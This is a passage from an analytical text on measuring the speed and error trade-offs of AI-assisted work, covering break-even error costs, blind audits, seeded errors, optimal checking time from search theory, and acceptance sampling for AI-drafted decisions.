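To judge the effects of speeding up a process, an organisation has to compare how much staff time each case takes and how often the result is wrong under the old and new processes. Staff time is fairly easy to record. Errors are much harder to count, because someone has to work out the right answer to thousands of cases that looked finished. Organisations therefore tend to rely on signs of careful review that are easier to measure, but each of these can mislead.

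### Putting a price on the extra errors

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted page of company figures, which would take 90 minutes to produce by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes without checking it. If the organisation measures only time, the second analyst looks more efficient, but someone else will have to find the two wrong figures and deal with the consequences.

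To compare the old and new processes fairly, an organisation first assigns similar cases to each at random. Staff then record all the time they spend on a case until someone uses the result, including instructing the software, waiting for it, and reviewing and correcting the draft. Repairs after that point are part of the cost of an escaped error, so adding them to the working time as well would count them twice against the new process. Lijo admits that an earlier version of his method double-counted repairs in a similar way.

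Three short calculations follow:

time saved per case = average minutes with the old process − average minutes with the new one

extra escaped errors per case = share of results wrong with the new process − share wrong with the old one

break-even error cost = time saved per case ÷ extra escaped errors per case

Suppose a new process saves 18 minutes per case but lets through three more errors per 100 cases. That is 1,800 minutes saved per 100 cases, so the process saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes, or ten hours, to correct. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a treatment is worth its price.

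An organisation doesn't need to decide how much time preventing an error is worth if the new process is both faster and more accurate, or both slower and less accurate. If the new process is slower but more accurate, the organisation compares the time it adds with the errors it prevents. A process that takes five more minutes per case and prevents two errors per 100 cases adds 250 minutes for each error prevented, so it is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than that.

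Minutes of staff time are a poor measure of the harm done by a wrongful arrest, though they suit a billing mistake. The calculation can still be useful for wrongful arrests because it reveals a judgement that managers might prefer not to state. If they adopt a process with a break-even point of 600 minutes per error, they are treating a wrongful arrest as less serious than the loss of ten hours of staff time.

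### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested AI with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In one task, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the AI processed the numbers correctly but missed the key point in the interviews, and consultants tended to accept its wrong conclusion.

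| Group | Average minutes | Correct | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting | 26.2 | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

Lijo calculated the break-even times from the published results. Consultants who had the introduction to prompting saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. AI was therefore worth using on this task only if someone could find and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245), which is barely longer than the whole task took without AI. Allowing for chance in the error rates alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 33 to 83 minutes. If a client has already invested in the wrong brand, undoing the mistake would take much longer than that.

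The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4, a 2023 model, would do badly, so the result doesn't show the effect of using AI in consulting generally. On a set of 18 other tasks, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better answers. A firm that averages over both kinds of work could overlook the extra errors. Suppose one case in ten resembles the brand task, while on the other nine AI saves 20 minutes and adds no errors. The average saving is then about 19 minutes, with 2.5 extra errors per 100 cases, and the break-even point rises to 780 minutes per extra error. That average would justify using AI everywhere, including on the one case in ten where it does harm.

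Dell'Acqua and colleagues also asked graders to score how coherent and persuasive the brand recommendations were, without telling them the right answer. Consultants who had AI and the introduction scored 25 per cent higher than those without AI, and AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations too. If the firm had judged quality by managers' ratings of the reports, it would have concluded that AI made its consultants both faster and better.

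### People misjudge how much time they save

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared developers' estimates of the time AI saved them with their recorded working time. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The recorded times showed that they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

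The developers had logged those working times themselves, task by task. Their logs were usable, but their overall impression was wrong by about 40 percentage points. An office should therefore ask staff to log the time each case takes, rather than rely on a survey asking whether the new software saves time.

The slowdown is out of date. In February, METR (2026), the AI research organisation that ran the experiment, reported on a repeat with newer tools. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4 per cent less, although both results are compatible with no change. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't tell how long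 each task took. An organisation that wants a fair comparison should start measuring before its staff get used to the new process.

Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate the benefit. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of added value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One likely reason is that people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a minor dataset. These self-reports may also be inflated, since METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value.

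The same task times can also give different results depending on how they are summarised. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 80. The average of the two percentage changes is a 15 per cent increase, but the total time falls by 14 per cent, from 110 minutes to 95.

Lijo re-analysed the data from the 2025 experiment and found that AI increased the time for a typical task by 19 per cent and total working hours by 24 per cent. Total hours rose more because times varied more with AI, and a few very long tasks add more to the total than to the typical time. The increase in total hours was 34 per cent before adjusting for how long developers had expected each task to take, because the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be longer. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the share of tasks that AI speeded up could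 be anything from 3 to 82 per cent.

Managers usually want to know how many hours they will save, so total hours are the natural measure. They should choose the measure before they see the results, or they may pick the one that gives the most flattering figure.

### Auditing both processes blind

In a blind audit, someone re-examines finished cases without knowing how each was decided. The organisation has to audit the old process as well as the new one, because people made mistakes before the organisation used the software. An error rate of 3 per cent in AI-assisted decisions shows that speed has made decisions less accurate only if the old rate was lower.

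Auditors should work out the answer from the original evidence before they see the decision or any AI summary. The style of a letter can reveal that software wrote it, so a clerk could give the auditors only the decision and the amount, in a standard form.

Auditors miss errors too. If they find 80 per cent of the errors in both processes, true error rates of 2 and 3 per cent will look like 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. This shrinks the measured difference but does not create one where none exists. The comparison becomes misleading if auditors are better at finding the errors typical of one process. For example, they may easily spot the wrong amounts that tired clerks entered but miss the omissions that are common in AI drafts.

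A rise in a low error rate takes a large audit to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the approximate sample size is:

cases from each process = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong results with the old and new processes. For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases from each process.

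| Wrong with old process | Wrong with new process | Cases to audit from each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,100 |

At ten minutes per case, the audit in the third row would take about 1,270 hours. A smaller audit may not show which process has the higher error rate. If an office audits 400 cases from each process and finds 8 errors in the old one and 12 in the new one, the true difference could be anywhere from 1.2 percentage points in favour of the new process to 3.2 points against it. The office can spread the larger audit over a year by checking 320 cases a month from each process.

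The formula assumes that cases are independent, but cases from the same reviewer tend to resemble one another. In Lijo's simulation of a study with 16 workers, 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated without allowing for this contained the true value only 88 per cent of the time. An office with few reviewers needs to audit more cases than the table lists.

Searching the results afterwards for types of case that the software handles well is also risky, because some types will look reliable by chance. Lijo simulated 200 kinds of task on which an AI had an 80 per cent chance of being right. After ten attempts at each, the AI had been right at least nine times on about 38 per cent of them, and its average score on those was 93 per cent. An organisation can avoid this error by defining the types of case in advance, or by choosing them from half of the audited cases and measuring the software's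 accuracy on them in the other half.

### Planting errors on purpose

A blind audit measures how many errors escape review, but it shows little about how well individual reviewers are working. To measure that, an organisation can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work and see whether reviewers catch them. Airports have done this for many years. While a security officer examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, the machine occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife. When the officer spots a threat, they press a button and learn immediately whether it was planted.

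Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted threats at a European airport over four years. Officers who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Planted threats can therefore show which officers are better at finding real ones. About 100 per officer were enough for a rough comparison, but it took 214 on average to reach the minimum reliability that Buser and colleagues recommend when a low score has consequences for the officer.

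The score is less reliable as an estimate of how many real threats officers find. In the covert tests, they found 79 per cent of the threats, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. An airport that took a 90 per cent score literally would expect officers to miss ten real threats in every 100, but at a true rate of 79 per cent they would miss 21.

Some planted images are easier to spot because they look artificial. For example, a bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found this fault in about one image in six. It estimated that without the fault, the share of planted threats that officers miss would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent, so odd angles are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Officers' scores also rose over the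 four years, perhaps because they recognised images they had seen before.

Planted errors in text or computer code can be too easy in the same way. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on bugs in chip designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs, probably because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that looks right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) placed errors in scientific papers and found that almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones, so a manager who wants a good score can plant obvious mistakes.

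The organisation's own audits are probably the best source of seeded errors. An office can plant mistakes in new drafts that resemble those it previously missed, including omissions, which are easy to forget when inventing errors. It also needs a reliable way to remove each one before the decision takes effect. Even realistic errors may make the process look better than it is, because people search harder when they find something more often. The airport aimed to plant a threat in 2.9 per cent of bags, far more than contain a real bomb. That probably makes officers more vigilant, which is one reason for doing it, but their score does not measure how well they would search without the planted threats.

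### Cheaper signs of careful review

Most software already records how long a reviewer had a case open. A very short time suggests little scrutiny, as with the 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna. A long time is weaker evidence of careful review, since the reviewer may have left the case open while doing something else. Averages also hide a reviewer who spends half an hour on one case and approves the next 20 unread.

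A record of which documents the reviewer opened is more useful. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in a financial brief and could look each one up in company filings. In one part of the experiment, 30 per cent of the briefs contained a planted error. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it let no errors through. When he told it that only 3 per cent of the briefs were wrong, it looked up seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5 per cent of all briefs went out with an error. All 16 errors that escaped in these tests came from reviews that had never opened a line exposing the error. People are less consistent, and the breast-screening experiment with eye tracking suggests that they can look at a problem and still dismiss it. A log of opened documents therefore shows the maximum number of errors that review could have caught.

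The share of cases that a person reviewed is also easy to calculate, but it does not show whether the office exempted simple changes of address or its most complicated claims from review.

Approvals without comments are even harder to interpret, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to add to a correct draft. A drop in comments over time may still be a warning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers of open-source AI research code wrote roughly half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but the rate would also fall if they wrote the same number of comments on longer changes.

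An override, where a reviewer rejects or changes the machine's decision, at least shows that someone intervened, but it helps only if the machine was wrong. In the table, two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers in both offices override 5 per cent of all recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 5 |
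| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 45 |
| Final decisions that are wrong | 20 | 90 |

Office B would have done better to accept every recommendation, yet both offices report the same override rate. The AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* had a milder form of this problem, since they missed few bugs but rejected about 22 per cent of the correct designs. An organisation can interpret its override rate only after someone has established the right answer for a sample of both accepted and overridden cases.

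### When a measure becomes a target

These signals are most informative when nobody has a reason to influence them. If managers require at least three minutes per case, reviewers can leave the page open without reading it. If managers reward comments, reviewers can make trivial ones. A quota for overrides is worse, because a reviewer who receives good drafts can meet it only by changing correct decisions.

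A target can be misleading even when nobody cheats. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers met their target mostly by submitting more code changes each day. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The count was fairly accurate, but it didn't measure human review, which had declined.

Airports have a similar problem when they test officers with fake images of threats. The European Union requires extra training for officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores. Officers then benefit from learning to recognise the fake images, which is a different skill from finding a bomb. Buser and colleagues recommend continuing the covert tests and replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

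An office can reduce these problems by using seeded errors to judge the process rather than to set individual bonuses, and by keeping the blind audit independent of the managers whose results it measures. It can also check whether its measures disagree. If review times rise and silent approvals fall while the audit finds as many errors as before, staff have probably learned to appear careful without catching more errors.

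### One page for a claims office

Suppose a home-insurance office introduces software that recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim. For six months, the office randomly assigns half of its 24,000 claims to the new process and handles the rest the old way. Before starting, it defines which claims count as complicated. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
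| Claims handled | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Staff minutes per claim until the decision goes out | 50 | 36 |
| Median days a claimant waits | 9 | 6 |
| Claims in a blind audit | 3,840 | 3,840 |
| Wrong decisions in the audit | 77 (2.0%) | 115 (3.0%) |
| Wrong decisions among 3,000 simple claims | 30 (1.0%) | 30 (1.0%) |
| Wrong decisions among 840 complicated claims | 47 (5.6%) | 85 (10.1%) |
| Audited claims with a wrong recommendation | – | 384 (10%) |
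| Wrong recommendations that staff overrode | – | 288 (75%) |
| Right recommendations that staff overrode | – | 19 |
| Seeded errors that staff caught | – | 252 of 300 (84%) |
| Claims in which staff opened the evidence | 97% | 81% |

The new process saves 14 minutes per claim and adds one wrong decision per 100 claims, so it saves about 1,400 minutes for each added wrong decision. It breaks even if the harm from one wrong decision is equivalent to that much time. Given the uncertainty in the audit, the true break-even figure could be anywhere from roughly 800 to nearly 5,000 minutes.

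Suppose a wrong decision loses the office and the claimant 600 minutes between them. The office should then not use the new process for complicated claims, even though it looks worthwhile overall. All the extra errors are in those claims, where the process saves 20 minutes per claim but adds 4.5 errors per 100, so it saves time only if each error loses less than about 440 minutes. If the office counted only the 240 minutes its own staff spend correcting a mistake, it would reach the opposite conclusion, because it would leave out the claimant's lost time.

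The lower rows help explain the 115 errors. Staff missed 96 of the 384 wrong recommendations and turned 19 right ones into wrong decisions. They caught 84 per cent of the seeded errors but only 75 per cent of the real ones, so the office should make its seeded errors harder. It should also find out why staff no longer open the evidence in nearly a fifth of claims. Claimants do get an answer three days sooner, a benefit that a calculation in staff minutes leaves out.

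At 20 minutes per claim, the audit took 2,560 hours, almost as many as the 2,800 that the new process saved during the trial. Auditing at that rate permanently would make no sense, but a one-time audit can be worthwhile because the office handles 48,000 claims a year and might use the software for a long time. If the office had adopted the software for every claim without an audit, each year it would have saved about 11,200 hours and unknowingly made about 480 more wrong decisions.

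## How much review is enough?

A reviewer should spend another minute on a draft only if that minute will save, on average, more than a minute of trouble later. To know when to stop, an organisation has to estimate how often drafts are wrong, how quickly a reviewer finds an error, and how much harm a missed error does. A simple formula developed for hunting submarines in wartime combines these three estimates.

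### When another minute stops paying

During the Second World War, the US Navy had to find hostile submarines with limited time and equipment. Its Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group developed what became search theory, according to *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023). Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, set out how to distribute the searching effort, and Lijo applied the same mathematics to a person looking for an error in an AI draft. If the draft contains an error and the reviewer has no idea where it is, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

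detection rate = 1 − exp(−V ÷ κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time to find an error, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63 per cent of errors in five minutes, 86 per cent in ten and 95 per cent in fifteen.

An error takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and costs someone c minutes if it escapes, so finding it saves c − R. In Lijo's example, R is 10 minutes and c is 600. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts are wrong. The first minute of checking finds an error in 1.8 per cent of drafts, which saves almost 11 minutes per draft on average. After 12 minutes, only 0.9 per cent of drafts still contain an error, and the next minute saves slightly less than a minute. The reviewer should stop at about that point. In general:

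break-even error rate = κ ÷ (c − R)

best checking time = κ × ln(draft error rate ÷ break-even error rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The break-even error rate is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85 per cent. If drafts are wrong less often than that, the errors a check would catch don't justify the time it takes. At a draft error rate of 10 per cent, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes per case, so a reviewer with six hours a day can handle about 29 cases a day, or 27 if the same person makes the repairs.

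Suppose 58 cases a day arrive instead. If the reviewer gives each one about six minutes, the share of cases that go wrong rises from 0.85 to 2.9 per cent. Because the number of cases also doubles, escaped errors rise nearly sevenfold, from one every four days to 1.7 a day. A second reviewer would spend 360 minutes a day and save about 700 minutes of later trouble. If the organisation cannot hire one, spending six minutes on every case is better than fully checking 29 cases and skipping the other 29, which would let 3.1 errors a day through.

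That comparison assumes that all cases are equally risky. If half the drafts have an error rate of 18 per cent and half have 2 per cent, the reviewer should spend 15.3 minutes on each of the first kind and 4.3 on each of the second. That averages 9.8 minutes per case instead of 12.3, without letting more errors through. The saving depends on telling the two kinds apart before reading them.

### Better drafts make the work faster but not cleaner

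The formula has a surprising consequence for an organisation that buys a better drafting tool. The table uses the same costs as before and assumes that the reviewer always spends the optimal amount of time checking.

| Draft error rate | Minutes of checking | Cases in six hours | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 23 | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 29 | 92% | 8.5 |
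| 5% | 8.9 | 41 | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 84 | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | – | 0% | 5.0 |

As long as the draft error rate is above 0.85 per cent, better drafts don't reduce the number of errors that escape per case. The reviewer always stops when the remaining risk has fallen to the break-even rate, which happens sooner with a better draft. If the reviewer uses the saved time to handle 84 cases a day instead of 29, nearly three times as many errors escape each day.

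The detection rate falls from 92 to 58 per cent between the second and fourth rows even though the reviewer has done nothing wrong, so a falling rate does not prove carelessness. Some of the misses in Wolfe's experiment with rare tools may also have occurred because people sensibly gave up sooner when they were unlikely to find anything.

An organisation that wants fewer errors to escape review should make them easier to find, for example by having the software link each figure to the payslip it came from. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5 and 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, the best checking time falls to 7.9 minutes and escaped errors fall to 4.2 per 1,000. Halving the draft error rate instead saves slightly less time and does not reduce escaped errors.

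A better tool may also leave errors that are harder to find. If it halves the draft error rate from 10 to 5 per cent but doubles κ to ten minutes, the best checking time falls only from 12.3 to 10.8 minutes. The organisation would see better drafts and faster work, but the errors that escape review and reach its customers would double to 17 per 1,000.

The constant rate of 8.5 escaped errors per 1,000 depends on the reviewer reading for a fixed time, even after finding an error. Lijo calculated that if the reviewer stops at the first error, 6.0 errors per 1,000 escape at a draft error rate of 30 per cent, 7.7 at 10 per cent and 8.4 at 2 per cent, so slightly more errors escape as drafts improve.

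### Too much trust costs more than too little

Reviewers rarely know the true draft error rate. The next table shows what happens if 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and the reviewer's estimate is ten times too high or too low. The last column gives the total minutes lost, including the harm from errors that escape review, compared with a reviewer who knows the true rate.

| Reviewer believes | Minutes of checking | Escaped errors per 1,000 | Minutes lost per case |
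|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of drafts are wrong | 0.8 | 85 | 33.5 |
| 10% of drafts are wrong | 12.3 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Every draft is wrong | 23.9 | 0.8 | 7.0 |

Trusting a tool too much does almost five times as much harm as distrusting it by the same amount. An overly suspicious reviewer wastes less than 12 minutes on a draft, while an overly trusting one saves about that much time but lets ten times as many errors through. An office that does not know how good a new tool is should therefore start by assuming a high error rate.

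### When a reviewer can read every line once

The formula assumes a search that never quite finishes, which fits an aircraft searching an ocean better than a clerk checking a two-page letter. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought the assumption fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others. When Lijo tried two detection curves with other shapes, the formula for the best checking time no longer held. A reviewer with too much trust still worked faster and let more errors through in 11 of 12 comparisons.

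Suppose a clerk can check a letter line by line in ten minutes and will find any error. The clerk is equally likely to find the error in any of those minutes, so if the first is worthwhile, so are the other nine. The clerk should read the whole letter if more than 1.7 per cent of letters are wrong (10 ÷ 590), and otherwise none of it. W. Edwards Deming, an American expert on quality control, proposed almost the same rule for factories in 1986. As Baudin (2017) explains, Deming divided the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces was above that figure, and otherwise none.

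Under this rule, a better drafting tool can make the final results worse. If 5 per cent of letters are wrong, the office reads all of them and catches every error. If the tool improves and only 1 per cent are wrong, the office stops reading, and ten people in every 1,000 receive a wrong letter. The time saved outweighs the harm from those errors, but the ten people are worse off.

Factory researchers used similar models to decide how fast people should work. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*, for example, follows earlier work that balanced the cost of time against the cost of errors. *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search* (Drury and Chi, 1995) tested such a model on ten students who inspected circuit boards with different defect rates and costs. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans,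 which Drury and Chi describe as optimal. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* reports on a harder task, in which ten people had to both search and judge what they found. They still responded to the odds and the costs but often used simpler rules. Reviewing a file of payslips and interview notes is probably more like the harder task, so an office should not expect its reviewers to find the best checking time by instinct.

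The reviewer's best choice may also be not to use the software. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this option in its model and describes cases in which using AI is worthwhile only because the worker can check it effectively. In Lijo's example, the total for a case is 18.3 minutes at a draft error rate of 10 per cent: 12.3 for checking, 0.9 for repairs and 5.1 for the errors that escape. If a clerk can write each letter by hand in ten minutes and makes a mistake in 1 per cent of them, the total falls to 16 minutes.

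### What it takes to justify skipping review

By this reasoning, an organisation may skip review if the draft error rate is below the break-even rate. It has to audit drafts to estimate the error rate, because it can't rely on a vendor's brochure. If the auditors find no errors in n drafts, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works because a tool with an error rate of 3 ÷ n would produce n correct drafts in a row only about 5 per cent of the time.

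With a break-even rate of 0.85 per cent, the office needs 352 audited drafts without an error, which takes 117 hours at 20 minutes each. The number rises to about 440 if the auditors notice only 80 per cent of errors. An office that wants to allow for one error has to plan for about 560 drafts from the start. The results apply only to the kind of case the office audited.

Even a good tool will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5 per cent, well below break-even, it has only a 17 per cent chance of getting through 352 drafts without an error. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 70 per cent.

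The 95 per cent standard is also stricter than the model requires. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper limit can backfire when someone uses it in a further decision, and recommends using all the available information about the likely rate. Because the model compares average costs, it uses the average of the plausible error rates rather than the worst of them. If the office starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, that average falls to break-even after about 116 clean audits. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high rates, requires only about 58. An office that knows a similar tool made errors in 3 per cent of cases should require more clean audits than either assumption does. The case for requiring 352 is strongest when the people a wrong guess would harm are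 not the ones who save the time.

A clean audit also goes out of date, because the supplier may update the model, the law may change, or different kinds of people may start to apply. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates how long a check of an AI system's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy) remains valid if the system drifts at a steady rate. It divides the largest acceptable change by the change per month. With assumed rates of drift, the result is six months for content moderation, two months for medical AI and 17 hours for financial trading. These figures illustrate the method and do not measure any actual system, but the same calculation works for draft errors. If a tool starts with an error rate of 0.3 per cent and gets worse by 0.1 percentage points a month, it passes the break-even rate in less than six months, and an office that stopped auditing after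 the 352nd draft would not notice.

### How factories tighten and relax inspection

Manufacturers have long adjusted inspection to a supplier's recent record. The US military developed its sampling tables during the Second World War so it could accept munitions without inspecting every item. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, these tables became a military standard in 1950 and an international one in 1974. The current edition is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). The methods can also be applied to records and administrative procedures, which the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) lists among their uses.

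Buyer and supplier first agree on an acceptance quality limit, the highest average share of defective items they consider satisfactory. Inspectors then examine a random sample from each batch and use it to accept or reject the whole batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the plans for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a limit of 1.5 per cent. The last two columns show roughly how often a batch would pass.

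| Inspection | Sample | Accept with up to | Passes if 1.5% are defective | Passes if 5% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 50 | 3 defects | 99% | 76% |
| Normal | 125 | 5 defects | 99% | 40% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 defects | 88% | 12% |

Inspectors start with the normal plan. If they reject two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, they switch to tightened inspection, and they return to normal only after accepting five in a row. If they reject five batches under tightened inspection, they stop accepting batches under the standard until the supplier has fixed the cause. Under the normal plan above, a supplier needs 30 points to earn reduced inspection, which uses a smaller sample. Each batch that would have passed under the next stricter limit earns three points, and any other batch resets the score to zero. A supplier therefore needs ten such batches in a row to qualify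 for reduced inspection and loses it after one rejected batch, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

Suppose a benefits office prepares 2,000 AI-drafted letters a week and audits 125 of them before sending any. A faulty update then makes 5 per cent of the letters wrong. The office rejects most of the weekly batches and checks every letter in those. On average, it switches to tightened inspection after three or four weeks and stops using the tool after about nine. If it had always used the smaller sample, about three in four of the faulty batches would have gone out. *Attribute Sampling Plans* says that factories likewise lose the standard's protection if they ignore the switching rules.

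ISO intends the method for a series of batches from one producer using one process. By that logic, an office should treat an updated model as a new supplier and return to normal inspection. The 2026 edition also adds a procedure for skipping inspection of some randomly chosen batches from qualifying suppliers. For a benefits office, this would mean sending some weeks' letters without an audit.

Acceptance sampling controls the average quality of batches, but it does little to protect any one person. In a batch of 2,000 letters with a 1.5 per cent error rate, 30 are wrong. The sample finds about two of them, the batch almost certainly passes, and the other 28 go out. Deming rejected the method because, he said, it guarantees that "some customers will get defective products". The military standard is unsuitable where buyers can expect only a few defects per million, and ISO has a separate clause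 for critical defects. Sampling therefore helps reviewers notice that a drafting tool has got worse, but it is not a reliable way to prevent a wrongful arrest.

### What the price of an error leaves out

The most important figure in Lijo's model is the harm from an escaped error, measured in minutes, and it is usually the figure an organisation knows least about. If the harm is 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the best checking time at a draft error rate of 10 per cent roughly doubles, from 12.3 to 23.9 minutes, but the number of clean audits needed to skip review rises tenfold, to about 3,600. A rough estimate of harm may therefore be good enough for setting the checking time but not for deciding whether to stop checking.

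Rare disasters make the guess especially unreliable. Suppose 99 of every 100 escaped errors take an hour to put right and the other takes about 900 hours. The average is 600 minutes, as in the original example. But an office that has seen 50 escaped errors has about a 60 per cent chance of having seen none of the disasters. If it had seen none, it would estimate the time lost per error at 60 minutes, which gives a break-even error rate of 5 ÷ 50, or 10 per cent. If 10 per cent of its drafts were wrong, it would conclude that checking was not worthwhile.

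The result also changes if the organisation ignores losses that fall on others. Suppose 120 of the 600 minutes fall on the office's own staff and 480 on the claimant. An office that counts only its own 120 will check each draft for about four minutes instead of 12 and miss more than five times as many errors, even if its reviewers follow the formula perfectly. To prevent this, the office would have to include the claimant's losses in the calculation, or a regulator or court would have to make it pay for them.

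Some harms do not convert into minutes even when everyone counts them. Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail, and the time that detectives saved on other cases does not compensate her. An organisation can instead decide how many errors it will tolerate and calculate the checking time from that:

checking time = κ × ln(draft error rate ÷ tolerated rate of escaped errors)

If 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, a reviewer needs 23 minutes per case to let through only one error per 1,000 cases, and can handle about 16 cases a day. The organisation still has to defend the figure of one in 1,000, but it no longer has to say how many staff hours five months in jail is worth.

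Lijo's model also leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer "corrects" a draft that was right. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that without a limit or penalty on false alarms, a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every draft. Its model fixes the false-alarm rate and adds together the evidence from human skill, an automated checker and a small baseline. The source of the evidence matters when an organisation replaces human checking with software that may fail. Suppose one team gets four units of evidence from people and four from software, while another gets all eight from software, and both have one unit of baseline evidence. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and an error of standard size, both teams miss about 9 per cent of errors, so human review appears unnecessary for the second team while the software works. If the software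 stops working, the first team misses 28 per cent and the second 74 per cent.

Finally, the formula assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. Suppose one error in 20 leaves no trace in the draft or the file, because the software left out something the patient said or nobody recorded the second employer. If 10 per cent of drafts are wrong, the reviewer will miss at least five errors per 1,000 cases, whether they spend 12 minutes on each case or a whole day. To catch those errors, someone has to ask the patient or phone the employer.

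## What protects review in a fast process?

Most safeguards use some of the time the software saved, so an organisation needs to know which ones catch enough errors to be worth that time. Researchers have run many experiments on pauses and prompts meant to make people think harder, with mixed results. There is better evidence for making a draft easier to check. The case for workload limits and gradual release rests more on arithmetic and experience than on experiments.

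### Making reviewers think first

Designers can interrupt a reviewer's habit of accepting the machine's answer, for example by hiding that answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three kinds on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for three quarters of the meals. In the forcing versions, participants had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose their own answer first. The three worked about equally well, so the table combines their results.

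| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

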